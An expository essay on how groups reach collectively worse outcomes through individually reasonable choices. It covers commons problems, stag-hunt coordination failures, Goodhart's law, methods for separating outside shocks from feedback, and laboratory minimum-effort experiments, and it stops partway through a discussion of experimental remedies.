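# How groups end up worse off when each member acts reasonably: commons problems, coordination failures and Goodhart's law

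## How sensible choices can leave everyone worse off

A collective failure is an outcome that leaves every member of a group worse off than another outcome the group could have reached. Fishing fleets can deplete the fish they depend on, and depositors can bring down a bank that would have repaid them all if they had waited. Some of these failures result from a mistake, but economists and game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have been more interested in those that happen without one. Three kinds of model account for most of these: the overuse of a shared resource, the failure to settle on the better of two stable outcomes, and competition on a measure that stops reflecting what it was meant to represent.

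In all three, each member acts reasonably by making a best reply, the choice that serves that member best given what they expect the others to do. A best reply need not be kind or farsighted. When every member's choice is a best reply to all the others, the group is in a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, and nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for the group, sometimes because of an externality, which is an effect of one member's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor gets paid for.

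Calling an outcome "bad" also requires a standard. The usual one is the Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A group in a collective failure has missed a strong version of this, a change that would benefit every member. The standard is deliberately narrow. If two people divide a fixed sum, no division is a collective failure, however unfair, because more for one means less for the other. Nor is it a collective failure when a rich grazier profits by crowding poorer neighbours off the common. Walter Blith, a writer on farming, saw the difference in 1652. In a passage that Banner (2018) reprints in *The Banality of the Commons*, Blith complained that everyone overstocked the unlimited commons, and that every four or five years a rot among the sheep wiped out whatever the "Oppressor"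 had gained at the neighbours' expense, so that in the end "little advantage redoundeth to any". The injustice became a collective failure only because the oppressor's gains were lost too.

### The pasture

Ten herders share a pasture, and each keeps either one cow or two. Each cow yields 25 units minus one for every cow on the pasture. If every herder keeps one cow, each gets 15 units. If one herder then adds a second cow, the eleven cows yield 14 each, so that herder gets 28 and the other nine get 14. If all ten herders add a second cow, the twenty cows yield 5 each and every herder gets 10.

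The herders can foresee this and still choose to keep a second cow, because it leaves its owner better off whatever the others do. If *k* of the other nine herders keep two cows, the tenth gets 15 − *k* with one cow and 2 × (14 − *k*), or 28 − 2*k*, with two. The second cow therefore adds 13 − *k*, which is always at least 4 because *k* cannot exceed nine.

| Other herders who keep two cows | Income with one cow | Income with two cows | Gain from the second cow | Combined loss to the other nine |
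|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 28 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 9 | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| 9 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 18 |

The last column shows the externality. Each new cow takes 1 from the yield of every other cow on the grass, and most of those cows belong to somebody else. So the only equilibrium has twenty cows. Going back to ten would be a Pareto improvement, raising everyone from 10 to 15, but no herder gains by going first, because the first to sell a cow falls from 10 to 6 while the other nine rise to 12.

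The first extra cow raises the group's total income from 150 to 154, and the total peaks at 156 with twelve or thirteen cows. A herder who counted his neighbours' losses equally with his own gain would still buy the eleventh cow but would refuse the fourteenth. The damage comes because the herders have no reason of their own to stop at thirteen.

A commons problem is a situation in which each user gains by taking more, whatever the others do, but all lose when all take more. The prisoner's dilemma is a similar problem for two people. The police hold two accomplices, and each does better by informing on the other, although both would serve less time if both kept quiet. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) notes that both problems involve narrowly self-interested people who meet only once and cannot make a binding agreement. It also describes the same mechanism in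 fisheries open to anyone. Each fisher considers the cost of his or her own effort but not how that effort raises everyone else's costs, so the fleet fishes more than is most profitable for it as a whole.

### Hardin and Lloyd

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the pasture example famous in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines "a pasture open to all" and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. He receives all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The overgrazing causes a loss of about −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

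Hardin used the pasture as a model to argue for limits on human reproduction. Parents have the child, and society bears much of the burden. He saw pollution as the same calculation in reverse, since a factory owner's share of the damage from untreated waste is smaller than the cost of treating it. He had no faith in appeals to conscience. He argued that people who heed them lose out to those who ignore them, and that over the generations conscience itself would die out. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he meant measures such as taxes, fines and parking meters.

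Hardin's claim that each man must increase his herd "without limit" goes further than the logic requires. If the ten herders above could keep as many cows as they liked, they would stop at 22 or 23, because another cow would no longer add to its owner's income. They would be poorer than with twenty cows, but the pasture would still yield something, as it does until the herd reaches 25. Whether a commons ends in waste or in ruin depends on how the resource responds to use, which the two-line sum with +1 and −1 leaves out. The sum also omits any rules among the users. Later criticism centres on that omission, which is why the Swiss village of Törbel became a standard counterexample. Hardin later limited his claim of ruin to an "unmanaged" commons in an article on the economics website Econlib.

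The cattle example comes from William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, who published two lectures on population in 1833. In a passage quoted by the British magazine The Land, Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common are "so puny and stunted". According to Banner, Lloyd wanted to fix a weak point in Thomas Malthus's argument that population would outrun the food supply because passion overcomes good sense. Lloyd thought good sense would produce the same result. He began with two people who work jointly and split the proceeds, so that each gets only half the benefit of any extra effort. Next he gave them a common purse, from which each spends a guinea with as little thought as half a guinea of his own. With many partners, the motive to work or to save disappears. Lloyd thought that having children and putting cattle on a common worked the same way. He concluded that overpopulation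 does not prove that people lack prudence, since the fault may lie "not with them as individuals" but with the way their society is arranged.

The idea is far older than Hardin. Aristotle remarked that what the most people share gets the least care, and English advocates of enclosure repeated the complaint for two centuries. According to Banner, Hardin's lasting contribution was largely the name.

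### The stag hunt

The second kind of model looks similar but works quite differently. In an example that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters must each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without seeing what the other does. It takes two to bring down a stag. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

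The game has two equilibria in which each hunter settles on one quarry. If both hunt stag, neither wants to switch, because switching to hare would lower their payoff from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, neither wants to switch, because a lone stag hunter gets 0. Both prefer the first equilibrium, but two sensible hunters can stay in the second indefinitely.

Both hunters keep choosing hare because each doubts that the other will join the stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that the partner joins, going for stag brings 4*p* on average and going for hare brings a certain 3. Stag is the better choice only if 4*p* is more than 3, so the partner must be more than 75% likely to join. A hunter who puts the chance at 70% expects 2.8 from the stag and rightly takes the hare. He may doubt the partner only because he suspects that the partner has doubts too. Larger groups need more confidence in each member.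 If ten hunters must all turn up, and each decides independently, each must be about 97% likely to turn up before the stag is worth the risk.

One hunter can solve this game by convincing the other that he will hunt stag. The other's best reply is then to hunt stag too, and the first, expecting this, has no reason to break his word. He also has no reason to lie, because a hunter who plans to take a hare gets 3 whether or not his partner hunts stag.

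In the pasture, the same assurance backfires. Suppose nine herders promise to keep one cow each, and the tenth believes them. He now gains 13 from adding a second cow, but would gain only 4 if he expected all the others to add one too. Trust raises the reward for breaking the agreement, and each of the other nine faces the same temptation. The herders need to change the payoffs. A fine of 14 on every second cow, a mild form of what Hardin called mutual coercion, would work because a second cow never adds more than 13. All ten would be better off voting for the fine if they expected the village to enforce it.

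In the strict sense, a "coordination failure" occurs when a group is stuck in the worse of two or more equilibria, like the hunters who are stuck with hares. Macroeconomists have used the idea to explain recessions, in which each firm cuts back because it expects the others to, although all could do well at a higher level of output. Others use the term loosely for every collective failure, including the pasture. But unlike the hunt, the pasture has only one equilibrium, twenty cows, so better information about one another's plans will not get the herders out of it. "Collective failure" works well enough as the general term, which leaves "coordination failure" for cases that a change of expectations could fix.

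The American economist Thomas Schelling studied the gap between individual motives and group results as a subject in its own right, above all in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). In his best-known model, households are happy to live in a mixed neighbourhood as long as their own group is not too badly outnumbered, yet they sort themselves into nearly separate ones. An observer who inferred the households' wishes from the map would get them wrong. Similarly, the twenty thin cows on the pasture don't prove that the herders are greedy, and the hunters who come back with two hares may not prefer hare.

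### Rewarded measures

The third kind of model begins with somebody who wants something hard to observe, such as good teaching, and instead rewards something easy to count, called a proxy measure. Competitors for the reward do best by raising the measure in the easiest way, whether or not that also serves the goal. If the reward depends on rank, much of the effort cancels out, because a competitor who matches a rival's higher score has spent effort without moving up. This often has the form of a commons problem, since each competitor gains by raising their score, whatever the others do. The model also adds a loss of information, because scores become a less and less reliable guide to the goal as they rise, and whoever set up the reward may go on trusting them.

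Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb for this loss. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the quantity of money to control inflation, and each naturally picked the monetary measure that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart observed at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) still use the original wording in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that he had meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and was surprised that people took it so seriously.

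The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's, and also stronger. He described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, whereas her sentence, taken literally, means that no measure stays good once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that go by that name, and the essayist Scott Alexander has used "Moloch" for the wider pattern in which competition makes everyone sacrifice something they all value.

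Goodhart's law is relevant to collective failure when the members of a group compete on a measure and would all be better off competing on it less. Neither wording of the law describes such a failure on its own. When a central bank loses control of the money supply, for example, the people whose behaviour changed may be no worse off.

Goodhart's evidence was also thinner than the word "law" suggests; he called it "some limited empirical observation". The oil shock of 1973–74, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust all came between the steady relationships of earlier years and his Sydney remark, and any of them could have upset the statistics even without a target. Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures that the central banks had chosen. That is a reason to suspect that targeting contributed, but it does not establish how much of the breakdown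 the shocks would have caused anyway.

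## How to tell an outside cause from a joint one

Goodhart's evidence could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the shocks, and the same doubt arises with most collective failures. A pasture may run out of grass, for example, after its herders have overstocked it during a drought. The drought is an outside cause (economists say exogenous) because the herders do not affect it. The overstocking is a joint cause (endogenous) because it results from the herders' combined choices. Both causes can be large at once, so evidence for the drought is not evidence against the overstocking, though people who argue about such cases often treat it that way.

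### Two comparisons

The test is to imagine two changes separately. In the first, outside conditions stay the same, including the drought, but the members choose together. The best result they could reach this way is the coordinated benchmark, and the gap between it and the actual result is the loss they could have avoided. (Researchers who study road traffic express this gap as a ratio, the price of anarchy.) In the second, there is no drought, but the members choose in the same way as before.

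Suppose that a pasture is worth these amounts to its herders, who share the total equally:

| | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Herders choose together and restrain themselves | 100 | 70 |
| Each herder uses the pasture freely | 60 | 10 |

The herders used the pasture freely, the drought came, and they ended up with 10. If they had chosen together, they would have had 70, so the first comparison gives 60. With normal rain they would have had 60, so the second gives 50. The two figures add up to 110, although the herders lost only 90.

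The extra 20 comes from counting the interaction between the two causes twice. Free use alone causes a loss of 40 and drought alone causes a loss of 30, but together they cause a loss of 90, which is 20 more than the sum. That 20 is the interaction. Removing either cause removes it, so both comparisons count it.

The ten herders of the earlier example show how an interaction comes about. Suppose a drought cuts every cow's yield by 3 units. If the herders choose together, they trim the herd to eleven and their best total falls from 156 to 121, a loss of 35. If they choose separately, each still gains by keeping a second cow, so all twenty cows stay and the total falls from 100 to 40, a loss of 60. The loss is 25 units larger on the crowded pasture because the drought hits more cows and no herder has a reason to sell one.

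There is no natural way to assign the interaction to either cause. A critic of the herders in the table can argue that the drought would have caused a loss of only 30 on a well-run pasture, and their defender can reply that free use would have caused a loss of only 40 in a normal year. Both are right, but neither has shown which cause the remaining 20 should be attributed to.

One way to divide the loss uses a rule that the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture. The rule introduces the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. If free use comes first, it adds 40 to the loss and the drought then adds 50. If the drought comes first, it adds 30 and free use then adds 60. The averages are 50 for free use and 40 for the drought, which add up to the full 90. With two causes, the rule always splits the interaction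 in half, whatever the pasture is like. This can mislead someone deciding what to do. A village that can change its grazing rules but not the weather stands to recover 60, which is more than the 50 the rule assigns to free use.

The comparisons fail when either cause alone would have been enough. If free use and the drought would each have reduced the pasture to nothing on its own, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both comparisons give zero even though the herders have lost everything. Two zeros after a real loss are therefore a sign that either cause was enough alone, or that the investigator has missed a third.

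In practice an investigator observes only one of the four numbers, here the 10. They have to estimate the other three from models, earlier years or similar groups elsewhere, and most disputes about real cases are about those estimates.

### Amplification

The table treats the herders' behaviour as a single switch. Often people also respond to one another after a shock, which turns a small disturbance into a large one. Suppose each member's action equals an outside condition *x*, the same for everyone, plus *b* times the group's average action. The average *A* then satisfies *A* = *x* + *bA*, which gives *A* = *x*/(1 − *b*). If a shock raises *x* by 1, the average rises by 1/(1 − *b*), which is 5 when *b* is 0.8.

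Following the reactions in turn gives the same result. The shock first moves everybody by 1. Everybody then sees that the average has risen by 1 and moves by another 0.8, then by 0.64, then by 0.512, and so on, and the steps add up to 5. The first unit is the direct effect, and the other 4 are amplification, the part of the change that comes from members reacting to one another.

As *b* approaches 1, the multiplier rises steeply, from 10 when *b* is 0.9 to 100 when *b* is 0.99, so a small error in estimating *b* produces a large error in the forecast. At exactly 1, every round is as large as the one before, and no finite average satisfies the equation unless *x* is zero. Above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the process continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as sellers running out of things to sell. A negative *b* means that people respond in the opposite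 direction to the average, which dampens the shock. If *b* is −0.5, a shock of 1 moves the average by two-thirds.

The formula measures only how far people move, and amplification can leave them better off. If pupils learn more when their classmates learn more, extra teaching for a few helps the whole class, and a high *b* is good. To find a loss, we have to compare the result with the coordinated benchmark. A group can also lose heavily without any amplification. In the drought just described, the ten herders kept twenty cows before and after, so none of them reacted to the others, yet they ended up 81 units short of what they could have had.

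### The Millennium Bridge

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, brought this distinction into the study of finance. They call risk "endogenous" when the shocks arise and grow inside a system, and "exogenous" when the shocks reach it from outside. Their first example is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened on 10 June 2000. Under the opening-day crowd, it began to sway so hard that some people clung to the side-rails. It then stayed shut for more than 18 months.

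A person walking at a normal pace pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons, a tenth of the vertical push, in a left-right cycle that takes about a second. The bridge happened to sway easily at that rhythm. When a thousand people walk independently, their pushes to the left and right largely cancel, but on the bridge everyone shifted to keep their balance when the deck moved, which pushed it further. A gust of wind could start the sway, and the walkers would keep it going after the gust had passed. Danielsson and Shin concluded that the chance of the whole crowd falling into step was close to one. In tests after the closure, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and then sharply when ten more joined them.

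Later research supports the feedback but disputes whether walkers falling into step started the swaying. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) still described a small sway that draws some walkers into its rhythm, and they then make it larger. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) accepted that large swaying required walkers to lock in with the bridge, but warned that treating crowd synchrony as the starting cause "may be an oversimplification". In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021), Belykh, Bocian and colleagues argued that the sway comes first and that any walking in step is a consequence of it.

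Their mechanism needs no agreement between walkers. Say two people put a foot down at the same moment and push sideways with equal force, one to the left and the other to the right. If the deck slides left beneath them, the leg pushing left leans further and pushes more, while the leg pushing right comes closer to upright and pushes less. The difference is a small push to the left, the way the deck is already moving. On average, then, each walker cancels a little of the bridge's damping, the friction that makes a sway die out. If each cancels 1/160 of it, a fifth of the damping is left with 128 people on the bridge, and a steady rhythmic push produces about five times the sway that it would on an empty bridge, as it does when *b* is 0.8. With 160 people there is no damping left, and the slightest movement grows.

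Belykh and colleagues tested the idea on three computer models, adding walkers one at a time. In the first model, the walkers could not change the timing of their steps, but the bridge still became unstable. In the model most prone to synchrony, the swaying began before the walkers fell into step. Field evidence also supports the idea. Crowds have set some 30 bridges swaying, and the most thorough study of their footsteps estimated that only 20% of the people walked in time with the bridge. At the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two kinds of sway at once, neither of them matched to the average walking pace. The well-known film of the Millennium Bridge shows heads and shoulders rocking together, but this doesn't establish that feet were landing together. One weak point is the assumption about how people keep their balance on a moving surface. Under one plausible rule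 they feed energy into the bridge and under another they take energy out, and few experiments favour the first.

On either account, the walkers' reactions are the joint cause. Once the crowd was large enough, removing the gust of wind would not have prevented the shaking on opening day, because any other small disturbance would have started it. The physicist Brian Josephson made a similar argument in a letter four days after the opening, comparing the walkers to several people who stand up at the same time in a small boat. Danielsson and Shin also described people shifting for balance, but they wrongly added that the crowd moved in lockstep. Correcting this strengthens their general point, because people can shake a bridge together without doing the same thing at the same time.

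### The crash of 1987

Danielsson and Shin say a system has endogenous risk when people react to their surroundings and their actions also change those surroundings. They compare such a system to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do, and criticize banks for managing risk as if they were playing roulette, where bets have no effect on the wheel.

The fall in share prices in October 1987 is one of the main cases. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a trading rule that sells shares as the price falls and buys them back as it rises. It was meant to limit losses by imitating a put option, which is a right to sell at a fixed price. This is a reasonable precaution for one small fund. When many funds do it, their sales push the price down, and the rule then requires all of them to sell again.

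Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October the American market fell by about 10%. The trading rules called for sales of around $12 billion, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had roughly $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday. Prices fell by more than a fifth that day.

The waiting sales are good evidence that the feedback existed, but they do not establish its size. Danielsson and Shin put formal portfolio insurance at about $100 billion, or 3% of the market, which makes the $8 billion about a quarter of 1% of the value of all shares. Sales on that scale can bring down a market only if buyers are scarce or many others are also selling. Danielsson and Shin think that others were selling through less formal devices such as stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell at a given price. The fall in prices does not measure the collective loss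 either, because people who bought on Monday afternoon gained from the panic of those who sold. An example of a common loss is that the market stopped working for everyone who needed to trade.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, divide a fall in prices into a part that reflects bad news and a part that comes from traders' reactions to one another. In their model, banks must hold enough capital to cover the loss they might make on a bad day. When banks have plenty of capital, they can absorb shocks, and prices swing less than the news alone would make them. When capital runs low, the same rule forces banks to sell into a falling market, which is prudent for each bank but makes prices swing more. In the formula above, *b* can therefore be negative in good years and close to 1 in a crisis, so an estimate from good years is a poor guide to a crisis.

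### The reflection problem

Even if *b* is constant, we can rarely work it out by watching what people do. A rise of 5 in a group's average could come from a shock of 5 with no mutual influence (*b* at 0), a shock of 2 with *b* at 0.6, or a shock of 1 with *b* at 0.8.

The American economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or both might respond to something else. Someone who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell which was true, however long they watched.

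*Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) uses the example of a school whose pupils get similar results. The pupils may influence one another, each working harder because the others do. They may respond to their classmates' characteristics, such as family income, rather than to their results. Or they may have no effect on one another, and do similarly because they have the same teachers or come from similar homes. Only the first explanation involves feedback. The difference matters to anyone paying for extra lessons, because the benefits will spread to other pupils and then return to those who had the lessons only if there is feedback.

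Measuring the pupils' backgrounds solves the problem only under certain conditions. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, derived the formula above, in which the group's average equals the outside influences divided by 1 − *b*, and asked when data on behaviour could separate outside influences from the group's influence. If pupils' backgrounds completely determine their group, the effects of background and group always occur together. If background has nothing to do with the group, every group has the same average and there is nothing to compare. The method can work only between these extremes, and only if the researcher already knows who influences whom.

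Better evidence comes from a push that reaches only some members. Suppose half of a class gets extra lessons that directly raise those pupils' scores by 2 points, or 1 point on average across the class. Without mutual influence, the other half would gain nothing, so a gain among them reveals the influence. If *b* is 0.8 (very high for a real school), the class average rises by 5, the pupils without lessons gain 4 and the pupils with lessons gain 6.

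Random assignment helps too, because it stops similar people from grouping themselves together, although members of a group may still share a teacher. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, in *Peer Effects in Networks*, find that knowing who is connected to whom can also separate the explanations. Suppose Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Carla, but Ann and Carla have never met. If something happens to Carla alone and Ann's behaviour then changes, the influence probably passed through Ben. This inference fails if the same changes in their surroundings affect all three. A more direct method is to ask people what they expected others to do, which Manski urged economists to do more often. Manski also wanted more experiments, but conceded that groups formed for an experiment may not behave like groups elsewhere.

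It can be just as hard to tell why people are queuing outside a bank. They may have come because they saw others queuing, or because they all read the same bad news. Bank runs are also complicated by the fact that a weak bank may survive until a certain number of depositors have withdrawn their money.

### Floods that look like fate

Investigators can also mistake a joint cause for an outside one. Jean-Paul Sartre described such a case in *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960). Chinese peasants clear trees from the hillsides to gain farmland, each on his own plot. Without the trees, soil washes into the rivers, the riverbeds rise and the plain floods. The flood looks like fate to the peasants, but Sartre remarked that an enemy who wanted to ruin them would have stripped the hills of trees, as they had done themselves. He called this counter-finality, because the peasants' work defeats its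 own purpose. He meant it as an illustration and did not try to measure how much of the flooding came from the felling. Measuring that would require estimating how much the plain would have flooded in the same rain if the peasants had decided together how many trees to cut.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster took over the term counterfinality in *Logic and Society* (1978) and narrowed it to cases where each person acts on a belief about the others that could be true for any one of them but cannot be true for all. Clearing one plot on a wooded hill does little harm, but each peasant wrongly assumes that his is the only one being cleared. Elster distinguished this from cases like the pasture, where people foresee what the others will do and still reach the bad result. Sartre's peasants are mistaken about one another, so telling them the truth might help. But it might not be enough, since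 a peasant who learns that all his neighbours are clearing their land has little reason to spare his own trees.

Whether the felling is an outside cause depends on how widely we draw the boundary of the group. It is an outside cause for a village on the plain that owns no hillside and can no more control the felling than the rain, but a joint cause for all the inhabitants of the river basin together. Similarly, a drought is an outside cause for the herders it strikes, even if emissions from the rest of humanity helped cause it. Widening the boundary can turn an outside cause into a joint one, and drawing it around a single person makes everyone else's actions outside causes.

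Where the boundary is drawn can also determine whether there is a collective failure at all. If the hill farmers gain more from new fields than they lose to floods, and the villagers below bear most of the damage, the villagers have a grievance. But restraint would make the hill farmers poorer unless somebody compensated them, so the only outcome that everyone in the basin would prefer is one that includes such payments.

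The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics defines the financial system very broadly. It counts regulators and policymakers as players, along with banks and traders, and holds that everything in the system results from their interaction. Few causes remain outside such a large group, so the conclusion that crises come from within is partly a matter of definition. The centre also recommends studying feedback more than triggers, because there are many possible triggers but few ways of amplifying them. That advice does not depend on how the group is defined. But an investigator dividing up a past loss needs to study both feedback and triggers, and has to define the group first and use the same definition in both comparisons. The people who could conceivably have made an agreement are usually a sensible choice.

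### A checklist from 2025

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, December 2025) proposed a quicker diagnosis based on five conditions: several people or organisations decide independently; each chooses between restraint and taking advantage, which harms the others; taking advantage leaves each one better off whatever the others do; all of them would prefer that everyone show restraint than that everyone take advantage; and there are serious obstacles to enforcing restraint. Dasdan called these conditions necessary and sufficient for a "structural tragedy", and found that all ten cases in the paper met all five, from overgrazing and bank runs to long working hours and the governance of AI. The paper uses "coordination failure" in the loose sense, for all ten.

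Two of the conditions are useful here. The preference for general restraint is a rough version of the first comparison. The condition on enforcement concerns whether the members could ever have reached the benchmark, which the two comparisons leave open.

None of the checklist's five conditions concerns an outside shock. The pasture in the table meets them all if nobody can enforce restraint, but so does a pasture where free use causes a loss of 1 and a drought causes a loss of 89. Meeting all five can therefore show that the members' incentives were bad, but not that those incentives caused much of the damage.

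The third condition, that taking advantage always pays, is too strict for some of the paper's own cases. Bank runs do not meet it, because a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in a sound bank has no reason to withdraw. The two hunters who settle for hares do not meet it either, although they are plainly in a collective failure. The condition can fail even when the only equilibrium is a bad one. Suppose one player always gains by taking advantage and the other does best by copying the first. Both then take advantage and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given the first player 3 and the second 4. This is the only equilibrium, but the second player would have done better to show restraint if the first had.

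The ten successes are also weak evidence. Eight are textbook examples of the kind of failure the checklist describes and two are the paper's own subjects, so the checklist was never tested on a case it should have rejected. The working-hours case also runs into the reflection problem. The checklist can't show whether firms keep long hours because their rivals do, because they face the same customers and laws, or because their employees prefer the income.

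In a later version of the paper, Dasdan concedes some of these points. Dasdan accepts that withdrawing is a depositor's best reply only if they expect others to withdraw, offers the checklist as a heuristic, and no longer treats the familiar cases as validating it. Dasdan also grades each condition from low to extreme and combines the grades into an index, on which bank runs, climate change and nuclear rivalry all score 1,000. The grades are Dasdan's own judgements of how severe the group's predicament is, so anyone who uses the index still has to find out separately how much of a loss came from outside.

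## Laboratory groups that fail when nothing outside changes

Most disputes about real collective failures concern numbers that nobody observed, such as what a pasture would have yielded under agreed limits. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so anyone can calculate what the group would earn by coordinating. The experimenter also controls what changes between rounds. If nothing changes and the group still earns less than it would by coordinating, the shortfall comes from the members' own choices. The drawback is that the subjects are mostly students playing for small sums in an artificial situation.

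### The minimum-effort game

The standard example comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In each round, every member of a group privately chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each then earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each member earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1, but a member who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only $0.10. The game is a stag hunt with more hunters and more choices. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) compares this kind of game to an assembly line on which the slowest worker sets the pace.

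One more unit of effort costs a player 10 cents and brings in 20 cents, but only if it raises the group's minimum. The best reply is therefore to match the lowest effort among the others, and any effort level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it. The equilibrium at 7 pays each player more than any other outcome in the table, so a player has a reason to choose less only if they doubt that all the others will choose 7.

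Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played up to ten rounds of this game without talking, learning the group's minimum after each round. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that their choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that after the third round the minimum was 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72% of the players had come down to 1. This was a coordination failure in the strict sense, because these players earned 60 cents a round less than the benchmark and those who still chose higher numbers earned even less.

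The students had understood the table. In a later phase the experimenters made effort free, so choosing 7 could never cost a player anything. In the first round of that phase 84% chose 7, and 96% did by the fifth. The experimenters then restored the cost of effort, which made high effort risky again. Within five rounds 84% of the players were choosing 1, even though they had just seen the group do well.

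Pairs did far better with the same payoffs. When two students stayed together, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs after every round, efforts showed no clear trend. A player might choose 7 for a round or two in the hope that a lasting partner will follow, but has little reason to do so with a partner who will be replaced after one round.

As in the stag hunt, a player in a larger group needs more confidence in each of the others. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50% chance that they all choose 7. That takes just over 50% confidence in a single partner, but about 95% in each of fifteen others who decide independently.

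Weber collected results from several experiments with games of this type:

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 in round five | Minimum of 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The rows come from different laboratories and slightly different games, and some contain very few groups. Still, the largest drop is between two players and three, where both samples are reasonably large.

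Group size alone does not cause the slide. Van Huyck and his colleagues ran another game in groups of nine, in which pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close each player came to it. Nearly all these groups settled on their first-round median within five or ten rounds, whatever it was. One cautious player can set the minimum in a group of any size, but cannot move the median of nine people much.

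Crawford explains the difference with a version of the game that has only two effort levels. If the whole population plays together, high effort is the better choice only if everyone else chooses it too. If the same people meet in random pairs, high effort remains better until half of them have switched to low effort. The large group's high-effort equilibrium is therefore fragile, and in the laboratory the ordinary variation in first guesses was enough to upset it.

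### Three ways out, and a fourth

Some large organisations do depend on their weakest member, and Weber suspected that many of them succeed because they start small. In each group of twelve students, he had two play alone for several rounds. The others then joined on a schedule that everyone knew, nearly always one at a time. In nine groups the newcomers had seen the minimum in every earlier round, while in three groups they waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds when they joined.

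Five comparison groups that began with all twelve members fell to a minimum of 1. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three kept a minimum of 7 as they grew to twelve members. Two others stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds at that size, but three had already fallen to 1 when they reached it. All three groups with uninformed newcomers were at 1 by the time they had eight members. Slow growth seems to work only if the newcomers know what the group has achieved and the older members know that the newcomers know it. The statistical support is modest because there were so few groups. A test that counts each group once finds only a borderline difference between the informed groups and the comparison groups.

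Group members can also learn the wrong lesson from a shared history. In one of the groups that failed, the minimum fell by one after a newcomer joined, and the members began to expect the same drop with each new arrival. Several then lowered their effort whenever someone was due to join.

Brandts and Cooper asked how a group that has already failed might recover. Their subjects played in fixed groups of four, as employees of an imaginary firm, and each chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort. An employee received 200 pesetas of laboratory money, minus 5 for each hour of their own effort, plus a bonus for each hour of the lowest effort in the firm. For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 pesetas. Moving from 0 to 10 hours therefore cost an employee 50 pesetas for certain and returned 60 only if all three colleagues did the same. On average, the move paid off only if each colleague was at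 least about 94% likely to follow. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the firms, and 33 of these had a higher minimum ten rounds later. In the firms whose bonus stayed at 6, the average minimum did not improve. The size of the rise made little difference. Among firms that had been stuck at zero, all four employees reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 firms with a bonus of 14, and in 8 of the 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10.

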